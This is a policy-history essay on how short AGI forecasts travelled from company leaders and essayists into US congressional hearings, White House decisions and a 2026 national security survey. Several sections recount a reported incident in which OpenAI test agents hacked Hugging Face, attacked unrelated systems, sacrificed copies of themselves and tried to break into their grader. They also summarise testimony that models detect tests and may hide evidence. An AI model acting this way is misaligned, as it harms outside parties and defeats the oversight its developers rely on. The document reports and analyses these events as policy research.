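Helen Toner had been more careful with company forecasts when she testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee in May 2025. She worked at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, and had sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. She said that the heads of the leading companies claimed they would probably reach AGI within two to five years, and that top researchers inside and outside the companies agreed.

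The witness quoted them in a footnote. Altman expected AGI during Trump's term, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was three to five years away. Amodei's statement that AI smarter than almost all humans was most likely in 2026–2027 comes from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. This citation is the third level of evidence, but it again came from a witness, not an official.

Toner acknowledged that the companies might be too optimistic, and she made two recommendations that would make sense even if they were. She wanted the government to protect the companies' trade secrets and to monitor what they were building. Unlike Clark, she told members both whose forecast it was and what to do if it turned out to be wrong.

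On 17 September 2025, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on the future of AI. The chair, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, said some experts thought AGI was a few years away and others thought it was decades away, if possible at all. The official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), also shows that one date was garbled within a few minutes.

Mace told Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that Elon Musk expected "the singularity" as early as 2026. Hammond explained that the word can mean the point at which AI builds its own successors and nobody can predict the result. He called 2026 "pretty aggressive" but expected something like it this decade. He leaned towards 2029, the date the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave for human-level AI in a 1999 book that Hammond read when he was young. John McGuire of Virginia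 then began his questions by saying that Hammond had predicted the singularity for 2026, and nobody corrected him.

Hammond cited better evidence in his opening statement, METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can do doubles every four to seven months. GPT-5 could handle tasks that take an engineer 2 hours and 17 minutes, so two more doublings would bring it to about nine hours, a full working day, in 8 to 14 months. He did not mention that METR's figure is the length of task a model completes half the time, so a listener might have concluded that GPT-5 could reliably do two-hour tasks.

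He also thought it plausible that the first "superintelligent AI scientists and mathematicians" would exist by the end of 2025, but no company claimed to have one by then.

Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings, whom the Democrats had invited, was "far more skeptical" of AGI because so little was known about it. McGuire also asked her when AGI would arrive, and she said only that it would take longer. Kinsey Fabrizio, who heads the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, told him she felt the same way.

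Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, read out a passage by the mathematician I. J. Good about an "ultraintelligent machine" that designs better machines and sets off an "intelligence explosion". A shared idea like this one is weak evidence that Aschenbrenner influenced Burlison, since Good published the passage in 1965, almost sixty years before Aschenbrenner used it.

### From an essay to the Congressional Record

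Clark's forecast can be traced across documents partly because Anthropic reused its own wording. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House a submission that cited *Machines of Loving Grace* and introduced the "country of geniuses" as a "useful conceptual framework". Clark's testimony used nearly the same sentence but did not mention the essay.

| Date | Source | Arrival of powerful AI |
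|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | As early as 2026, possibly much later |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's submission | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| June 2025 | Clark's written statement | "Could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027 |
| June 2025 | Clark's reply to Khanna | "Arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027" |
| September 2025 | Clark's written answers | Expected in "the 2026-2027 window" |
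| September 2025 | Hammond's testimony, citing Clark | As soon as the end of 2026 or early 2027 |

The later versions all omit Amodei's qualifier, "possibly much later." Readers of the essay would have seen it, but members of Congress had no reason to know about it.

Committee staff have a good deal of control over which forecasts members hear because they help choose the witnesses, though the majority party normally picks most of them. Nobody on the June panel argued that AGI was far off, though Mahnken said that AI's development was difficult or impossible to predict. But in September, Turner Lee and Fabrizio both doubted that the singularity was as close as McGuire had suggested. Staff also write background memos with suggested questions, and some committees keep these memos private. If a staffer summarised *AI 2027* in one, members might have discussed its ideas without knowing where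 they came from.

Witnesses submit written statements before they appear. These can be much longer than their five-minute spoken testimony, and they go into the record whether or not anyone asks about them. Witnesses can also talk to reporters. Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), published the morning Clark testified, described what he was going to say.

In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) answered follow-up questions in September from Moulton and from Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat who does not appear in the June attendance list. Since the hearing, the administration had allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Clark used Anthropic's forecast to object to this decision when answering a question about loopholes. He argued that the chips would help China during the two years when the company expected very powerful AI.

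Stevens had written that Claude consistently refused dangerous questions about biological weapons. Clark's figures showed that two Claude models refused only about half of 24 such questions (13 and 12), while DeepSeek's model refused 4. Clark repeated the figures in his answer but did not point out her mistake.

A week after Clark submitted his answers, Hammond cited his June forecast to a different committee. Defense One (2025), which covers the military, then reported Hammond's view that Kurzweil was "dead on" about 2029, adding that not all technologists agreed. Military officials could therefore come across a short timeline in the news they ordinarily read.

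The four witnesses' forecasts across the three hearings came largely from one group of people, so the repetition makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Toner quoted the heads of AI companies, Beall relied on them, Clark worked for an AI company himself, and Hammond cited Clark. METR's measurements were the main independent evidence.

### The hearing of April 2026

The select committee returned to AI on 16 April 2026, with a hearing on China's campaign to steal American technology. *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (Alperovitch, 2026) begins, "We are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher." Alperovitch said AI would transform every industry, battlefield and government, but his case for the importance of the contest did not depend on AGI. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, said China would buy what it could and steal what it could not, according to the South China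 Morning Post.

Yusuf Mahmood, a witness at this hearing, praised *Situational Awareness* by name. But he relied mostly on the AI companies' own reports of copying, and he also quoted a 2025 report by the select committee to its members.

Companies said that theft and copying had already happened, so members could act on them without accepting a forecast. The same was true of hacking. At another House hearing, on AI security, a speaker described models that could detect serious software flaws that until recently took skilled researchers months to find. "Frontier AI models are collapsing that timeline," the speaker said, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press.

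### What became of the bills

When the select committee met in June 2025, Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws as part of the budget bill. Clark wanted a federal framework, but told Moulton that without one Congress should keep the option of state rules open, since there was so little time to act. Moulton said he hoped this answer would influence his colleagues' votes. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Short timelines probably had little influence on the vote, because many governors and state attorneys general from both parties had objected to losing their powers.

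Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act on the day of the hearing, to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. In a similar but narrower step that December, Congress told the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. Moolenaar also promoted the Chip Security Act, which was still before Congress in late 2026.

The AGI Safety Act has not become law. Krishnamoorthi had said only that he was working on it, and by April 2026 Khanna had replaced him as the committee's senior Democrat. Krishnamoorthi said the bill would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to obey the laws that apply to people. It would have been hard to enforce, because nobody had a reliable test for either requirement. Clark told Khanna at the same hearing that experts still had to agree on tests for much narrower dangers, such as whether a model could help someone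 build a biological weapon.

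## The 2026 calls to slow down and the Senate testimony

In the 2025 House hearings, most witnesses who expected AGI soon wanted America to stay ahead of China. By September 2026, two of the best-known forecasters, Amodei and Kokotajlo, were calling for AI development to slow down. Officials had also begun to hear about real incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. An official who became more worried that autumn could have been reacting to the forecasters or to the incidents, so the order of events matters.

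| Date in 2026 | Warnings and incidents | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | |
| Late July | AI company employees publish an open letter | Two House members have introduced the FRONTIER Act |
| 31 August | | The House Intelligence Committee publishes a report that discusses AI |
| Second week of September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Members of Congress propose investigations; Trump says he has no concerns about extinction |
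| 12–13 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Trump rejects a slowdown |
| 25 September | | The US announces an AI dialogue with China |
| 29 September | | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 30 September | Kokotajlo testifies | A Senate subcommittee hears him |

### A break-in and an open letter

In July about a thousand AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. By OpenAI's account, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and METR published an investigation on 26 August. The New Indian Express opinion column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* picks out three of METR's findings: the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt,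 and the financial damage was small.

In an open letter at the end of July, employees of AI companies called for the industry to slow down and for the government to step in. In the New York Times report *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz write that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter. They say it deliberately echoed the one Albert Einstein sent President Franklin Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939. Einstein's letter at first led only to a small committee with a few thousand dollars to spend, and the Manhattan Project did not begin until 1942.

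News of the break-in spread slowly. On *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode, the writer Jasmine Sun remembered the letter as coming before the attack. She said that in mid-August people had noticed the attack but it "wasn't huge yet", and that politicians were talking about datacentres. She called the letter "the pacing letter", and Amodei probably took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from it.

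### Amodei's plan

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which worried him because he thought a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could do catastrophic damage. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

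This forecast is about a particular kind of damage, whereas his earlier ones were about when AI would match or surpass people. The period he gives ends in September 2027. Even then it will be hard to tell whether he was right, because he claims only that a swarm could have the ability to do this damage, and a capable swarm that never tried would leave no evidence.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders checking that they have done so, but he does not want them to stop training models. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models. He compares studying the dangers that way to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

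His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the access that its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law could forbid such an agreement, so they would need a waiver.
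3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to the New Indian Express column, Amodei describes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Companies can take the first step alone, and Anthropic promised to. The second step requires the government's help, and the third depends on the president, who had just said his concern was winning.

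### Slowing down and pulling ahead

Amodei still had the same requests on China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists them: stop selling China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling, and prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models without permission. He wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", a phrase that echoes the Biden administration. His reasoning was the same as in his January essay, where he argued that a lead over China gives American companies time to be careful.

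The New Indian Express column argues that this undermines the third step. It draws on a mathematical model of a two-player race, built by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, how much the winner gains, how much both lose if the AI escapes control, and how likely it is that the prize exists. The column thinks Amodei has in mind the case where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but taking away its chips does not have that effect. Yet Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

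The criticism is fair as far as a treaty is concerned, but chip controls may also let the leader slow down without one, because a laggard without chips can race and still not catch up. Amodei wants both the controls and a treaty, but the controls that make a slowdown safe without a treaty also give China a reason to refuse one. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a Lawfare article by Salib (2026), argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib thinks America must be prepared to threaten "throttling", and to give it up in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down.

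The first Chinese reaction came from Global Times, a state newspaper, which called the essay a "Cold War manual" whose real purpose was to contain Chinese AI, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). The essay's demands on chips made it an easy target, though the newspaper might have attacked any American proposal. The day after publishing the essay, Amodei told CBS News that the hardest dilemma in his plan was what to do if China did not slow down.

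### Easy endorsements

Within 48 hours the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI, too, would admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports both remarks). Musk's version leaves out most of what Amodei was asking for, because a company that keeps a powerful model to itself can still use it to build the next one.

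Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow. The company was preparing to go public and describing a market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader, which is a reason for the government to set the limits. Amodei also says he wants the government to set them for the later steps.

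### Trump's answer

Sanger and Volz report that on Thursday 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay appeared, a journalist asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was concerned that America would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win. The essay didn't change his position. On 13 September he said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers, and that whoever wins AI wins. Within three days of the essay he had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

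His main argument was that China would take America's place. ChinaTalk's December article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines whether it would. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. They follow by copying American models, learning from published methods and reusing techniques that others have already shown to work. If American companies released fewer new models, Chinese companies would have less to follow.

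The article describes two kinds of slowdown. Limiting the computing power or automation that companies use for research would reduce America's lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for another six months might barely reduce the lead, because Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. If these estimates are right, Trump's objection is much too strong. But holding models back, which is roughly what Musk had suggested, does little about AI that builds its own successors inside a company.

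The rest of the administration followed the president. Sanger and Volz describe "almost no substantive response" in Washington. They mention one earlier measure, an executive order from the start of the summer that set up a voluntary 30-day safety review for companies' new models. The review did not cover open-weight models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, spoke at a conference that week about keeping AI away from adversaries but did not directly address the recent break-ins.

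Some officials wanted to do more, according to people who had recently left the government. Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the federal cybersecurity agency until June, told the Times that there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president." He also said that technology executives had phoned Trump to complain about possible new policies, which the administration then changed or dropped. If Garcia is right, an essay that persuaded a mid-level official would have achieved little, because executives could complain to Trump and get the resulting policy changed or dropped.

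### The "failure of imagination"

The House Intelligence Committee had issued what sounded like a stronger warning on 31 August. International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) reported the committee as saying that a failure of imagination about AI could lead to a disaster on the scale of 9/11. The comparison came from the testimony of Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins University professor who had advised the Biden White House on AI. He was quoting the 9/11 Commission, which had used the phrase "failure of imagination" about the government's failure to foresee the 2001 attacks. The committee repeated his testimony in its own report, and International Business Times attributed the warning to the committee in its headline.

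The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) is mostly about how the intelligence agencies are organised. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report* estimates that about a tenth of it concerns AI, mainly the danger that terrorists will use it, for example to make biological weapons. The committee wanted to prevent this, and wanted the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster to stay ahead of America's adversaries. It discussed reports that China and Russia were stirring up opposition to new American datacentres, and worried that this would prevent compromises that "preserve America’s AI edge over China".

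Buchanan similarly advised the committee that the United States should keep leading in AI and do everything it could to deny China the same capabilities. In September he told the Times that governments can respond to exponential progress only too early or too late, and that the world had missed its chance to be too early. He worried about losing control of AI as well as about China, but the committee's report mostly covered dangers that intelligence agencies already knew how to describe.

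The committee's hearing on 21 July showed the same priorities. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that former officials said American agencies had not kept up with Chinese efforts to steal technology. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in five days earlier.

### Kokotajlo before the Senate

Kokotajlo testified on 30 September to the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. In his published opening statement, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he put the chance that AI companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. In November he gave a higher figure for a full intelligence explosion by the same date, which is harder to achieve, so he seems to have become more confident by then.

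He told the senators that companies with automated research would run swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People would be like the board of a company whose entire staff was AI, and would depend on the staff to explain what was happening. He also gave three reasons why the companies would find it harder to notice a misbehaving model:

- Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test says less about how they will behave elsewhere.
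- Researchers have been able to follow a model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes down, but this is becoming less reliable.
- Models are becoming better hackers than people, and might hide the evidence.

The Hugging Face attack supports the first point because, according to Kokotajlo, the agents involved had reasonable-looking scores on safety tests. It supports the third point less strongly, since investigators did find out what the agents had done.

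The first of Kokotajlo's two recommendations was to make the companies much more open. He said there had been several rogue swarms, but that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident, for six days on OpenAI's premises. He compared this to visiting Jurassic Park to investigate one death and being forbidden to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

The second was to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for research and development, and suggested a figure such as 10%. The rest could go to safety research and to customers, who would pay lower prices. A rough calculation shows how much time this might buy. The cut would leave a company with a fifth of its present computing power for research. If its total grew at the rate that Aschenbrenner used, half an order of magnitude a year, it would need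 this long to get back to where it started:

log₁₀(5) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.4 years, or about 17 months

The real delay could be shorter if researchers became more careful with experiments, or longer if computing power grew more slowly. Either way, it is close to the year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

Kokotajlo did not trust Amodei, Altman and Musk to do this voluntarily. He said they had all endorsed pacing but had not yet meaningfully done it, and he wanted the government to intervene. He suggested that the senators look at whether progress towards automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic visibly slows. This is a better test than a signed promise, although the companies produce most of the figures it relies on.

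A viewer in Sydney who watched the whole two-hour hearing summarized it in a comment under the statement. By his account, Hawley thought it critical to make clear when companies are liable for harm. The viewer says Kokotajlo agreed but thought liability would not be enough, because companies have so much to gain from being first and penalties come long after the damage. The comment is not a transcript, but it fits the politics around that time, when Vance also argued for liability.

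Axios reported in early September, before the hearing, that Hawley was opening an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The hearing therefore gave Kokotajlo a chance to influence an inquiry that had already begun.

### The dialogue and the accord

Two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump took two steps that resembled parts of Amodei's plan. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

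The essay probably had little to do with this. Exame, citing Reuters, reported on 14 September that the American and Chinese governments were already planning to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI that month. Amodei had published the essay only two days earlier, over a weekend. Officials from the two countries had held a first round of AI talks in 2024. In November, Amodei praised the new reporting channel in a footnote but did not claim credit for it.

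Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The auditor resembles the embedded evaluators in Amodei's first step, which could have had some influence, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised more than two weeks earlier to accept evaluators. But Trump opposed a slowdown, and he gave up very little by endorsing a measure that two of the largest companies had already volunteered for. Amodei's second step, a limit on the rate of progress, is not among the accord's main provisions. Kokotajlo testified the day after the signing, so his testimony cannot have influenced the accord.

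### What moved the officials who did move

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who helped lead the House Intelligence Committee's review, is the clearest case of an official whose public comments changed. At the committee's hearing on 21 July, he described AI as something that China, Russia and Iran use to produce fake voices, videos and messages. In September he told the Times that "Recent incidents like the Hugging Face hack are a real warning sign" of the risks the models themselves can pose. He did not name any essay. He was answering different questions on the two occasions and may have had both worries all along, but the reason he gave is more specific than any other official's.

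Many other members of Congress reacted to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI. He quit in the second week of September and wrote on social media that both companies claimed to be deeply concerned while speeding towards "superhuman systems that can hack anything". Sanger and Volz say that the news jolted Democrats and some Republicans "out of their lethargy", and that a flurry of proposals to investigate AI companies followed. Lawmakers and their aides told the Times that, until then, many of them had noticed AI only because voters disliked datacentres. Exame also reports that lawmakers were asking for new rules after warnings from two Anthropic researchers.

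This began before Amodei published his essay, so Congress was already paying attention. The essay may have kept the subject in the news, and people were probably impressed that rival chief executives agreed with one another. But David Sacks, who by then had left his post as Trump's AI adviser, dismissed Coxon's warnings as a coordinated media operation designed to frighten the public into accepting regulation.

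The break-in alone does not explain the timing either, since it became public in July and most of Congress took little notice for almost two months. METR's investigation in late August showed that the attack was worse than people had realised, and then an insider explained what it might mean. On *ModelTalk*, Sun argued that these fears merged with the anger about datacentres, uniting two groups that had distrusted each other. The incident set Coxon's post apart from earlier predictions, and the post may have kept the incident from being treated as only a computer security story.

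The influence of the texts is also hard to separate from that of the incidents, because the writers cited the incidents. Amodei gives the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and Kokotajlo mentioned it repeatedly in his statement. A senator who quoted either of them might have been reacting to the attack rather than to their arguments, but might just as easily have learned of the attack from them.

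Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced the FRONTIER Act by late July, before most of these events. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as a national version of state laws that make companies publish safety plans and report incidents. It would also let the government order an emergency shutdown. The bill predates the September essay, and the July incident is unlikely to have inspired it because a bill of this kind takes months to draft.

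### After the midterms

Members of Congress also had to consider the election on 3 November. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said that it was developing too slowly. Candidates therefore had a good reason to sound worried about AI even if they had read nothing by Amodei or Kokotajlo.

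Amodei's essay of 30 November outlined the law he wanted, so his September appeal had not produced one by then. He said that pausing AI altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful companies can make the risks very small. The same review notes that Amodei opposes any broad ban on state AI laws. This puts him at odds with the FRONTIER Act, which would permanently override such laws. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

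## What national security officials say they believe

On 4 March 2025, the New York Times published "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", an interview by its columnist Ezra Klein with Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI until that January. Buchanan explained what he expected and why, while Vance later mentioned a text he had read but said little about AGI itself.

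### Buchanan's forecast

Buchanan used a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. He was not sure that anyone would build exactly that within four years, but he expected something close to it, probably while Trump was president. That system would have a very wide range of abilities and be better than people at some of them. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit such a system.

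Buchanan believes transformative AI will probably arrive before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. The headline on Klein's piece went further, presenting this one former adviser's forecast as something the government knew. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus agrees that AGI will matter a great deal when it comes, but complains that Klein called it imminent "with too much certainty". The complaint applies less to Buchanan, who had qualified his forecast.

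Buchanan told Klein that he had watched clear trends from the White House, where he had no product to sell. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses short timelines as company hype. But his evidence still depended largely on the companies, because the trends were mostly in the performance of models they had built, and the government did little testing of its own before 2024.

He had also thought about the subject long before the essays appeared. In August 2020, as a researcher at CSET, he published "The AI Triad", which attributed progress in AI to data, algorithms and computing power. It discussed export controls as a way for the United States to use its advantage in computing power. He joined the White House the following year.

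In the interview, Buchanan connected AGI directly to chips. He expected AGI to bring large economic, military and intelligence advantages, and thought America had to keep its lead. He said DeepSeek was still short of computing power, and he wanted the export controls tightened. Amodei had argued much the same five weeks earlier, but Buchanan already thought chips mattered. If a belief in rapid AI progress influenced the first controls in October 2022, it came from people like Buchanan who were already in government, since nobody had written the essays yet.

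By 2025 Buchanan was also trying to persuade journalists, policymakers and anyone else who would listen to take the possibility of AGI more seriously, according to an Understanding AI article on what that would mean in practice. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* is more hostile, and cites the interview to support its claim that both the Biden and Trump administrations had acted as "chief enabler" of the AI companies.

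### Sullivan's warnings

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was more senior than Buchanan and less specific about AGI. In a speech in September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip controls, he said America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The previous policy was to stay a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan grouped computing with biotechnology and clean energy, and his argument would apply to any technology with military uses.

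In October 2024 Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security. Sullivan presented it in a speech at the National Defense University, where he said the government had to prepare for every possibility of where AI might be in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond. An official can plan this way without believing any one forecast, although 2027 was Aschenbrenner's date for AGI.

Sullivan sounded more alarmed in an interview with Axios in January 2025, days before he left office. He said the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China came out ahead. He warned of lethal weapons spreading to many more people, mass job losses and a flood of misinformation, all of which could happen without AGI. His statements are good evidence that senior Biden administration officials thought AI was urgent, but much weaker evidence that they expected AGI by a particular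 year.

### A survey of 111 professionals

Two former officials from one administration may not be typical. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed a larger group on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute. The think tank sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people answered a questionnaire of about 70 questions, and each could claim $150 for doing so.

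About 87% of the group were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Of those with government experience, 47% had worked at the Pentagon, 36% at the State Department, 33% in the president's executive office, 21% in intelligence and only 9% at the Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules. The published figures do not separate current officials from former ones.

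They were also unusually interested in AI. Of the respondents, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy at some level, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue. Officials who work outside AI policy and dismiss AGI were unlikely to be invited, and even less likely to spend up to 50 minutes responding. The percentages describe these 111 people and can't be applied to the whole government.

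| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI-like systems | Median best guess 2032; 63% by 2032, 80% by 2035 |
| Step from AGI to superintelligence | Median 2038; twenty people said it would never happen |
| AI operating outside human control within ten years | Median probability 33%; 87% of respondents said 10% or more |
| AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% put the probability at 10% or more |
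| Acceptable risk of catastrophe in exchange for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |
| Speed of development against safety | 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed |

### When they expect AGI

The survey defined AGI-like systems as having "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains", a higher standard than Buchanan's. The median of 2032 is five years later than Aschenbrenner's date, and slightly too late to count as a short timeline. The respondents work on AI and national security, and they answered two years after *Situational Awareness* and a year after *AI 2027*. If the essays had persuaded them to expect AGI by 2027, the median would be earlier, unless the survey's stricter definition explains the difference.

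Many of them were not practised forecasters. The researchers asked each person for the dates by which the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. These dates should run from earliest to latest, because an event cannot be less likely to have happened by a later date. Nineteen people, nearly a fifth of the sample, got the order wrong. The researchers kept the middle date in seventeen of these cases and reversed the sequence in the other two, so the medians are probably sound.

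Tkeshelashvili and colleagues observe that the dates are close to those of professional forecasters, and conclude that different groups have each noticed the same leap in AI's abilities. For comparison, they cite the AI Futures Model, from the organisation that Kokotajlo leads, and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, which sets a much lower standard. Metaculus also asks about a fuller kind of general AI, and in July 2026 its forecasters expected it to arrive in October 2032, almost exactly the survey's median.

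These groups may not have reached their dates separately, which would make their agreement less impressive. A Pentagon official who is unsure when AGI will arrive may well look up a forecast from Metaculus or Kokotajlo and give a similar date. The researchers do not report asking anyone what they had read, whom they had talked to or which briefings they had attended, so the survey cannot show whether this happened. Asking whether respondents had read *AI 2027* would have given better evidence of its readership in Washington than Vance's single remark. Even then, it would not have shown that reading it changed their views, because they might already have expected AGI early.

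### Losing control

The middle half of the answers on loss of control ranged from 15% to 75%, and the answers clustered towards the two ends. One reason may be that the question can be read in two ways. The published survey refers to AI that "operates outside human control", which could include an agent that escapes for an afternoon. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it". Someone could reasonably put the chance of any loss of control at 75% and the chance of a permanent one at 15%.

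The ambiguity matters more because of the survey's timing. At the launch event, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili pointed out that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and closed just before the Hugging Face break-in became known (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Hugging Face disclosed the attack the day after the last answers came in. On the looser reading, the event respondents were asked to forecast had arguably already happened.

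The Institute for Security and Technology then misreported its own result. It wrote that 33% of respondents "expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", but 33% was the median probability respondents gave. If all 111 people had said 33%, the median would be the same and none of them would have expected the scenario. Tkeshelashvili went further at the launch and called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control. The trade press was more accurate. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, gave the correct threshold. A congressional aide who relied on the press release would have been misinformed about what officials believe, much as members of Congress heard Clark's forecast without Amodei's qualification.

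Respondents also seem to think that losing control of AI would usually be survivable. The typical respondent put the chance of it happening within ten years at one in three, but only 40% of the sample saw at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, and a majority put the risk of extinction within fifty years below 1%. They worried most about how people would use AI. When asked to rank the threats that AI poses to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, while 39% chose people gradually handing over decisions to AI.

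### How much risk is too much

The think tank gave the most publicity to its finding that 61% thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they considered acceptable. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions behind this figure. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their acceptable limit, 9 in the same range, and 22 in a lower one.

People chose ranges, such as 1% to under 5%. Those in the middle group picked the same range for the risk and for their limit, so they may have thought the risk was slightly above the limit or slightly below it. Only 45% of experts placed the risk above their own limit, although a chart heading in the appendix describes them as most experts. The 34 people who placed the risk at or above their limit make up about three in ten of everyone who took the survey.

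The result is still striking for a group with so many military and intelligence careers. It suggests that a good number of national security professionals privately think their country is taking a risk they would not accept. Many of them may also think that stopping alone would be worse, since respondents were asked what society should accept, but not what America should do if China carried on. On the more practical question of speed against safety, they split almost evenly on either side of a balanced approach, and only 14% took either of the two strongest positions.

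### What they say about the government and regulation

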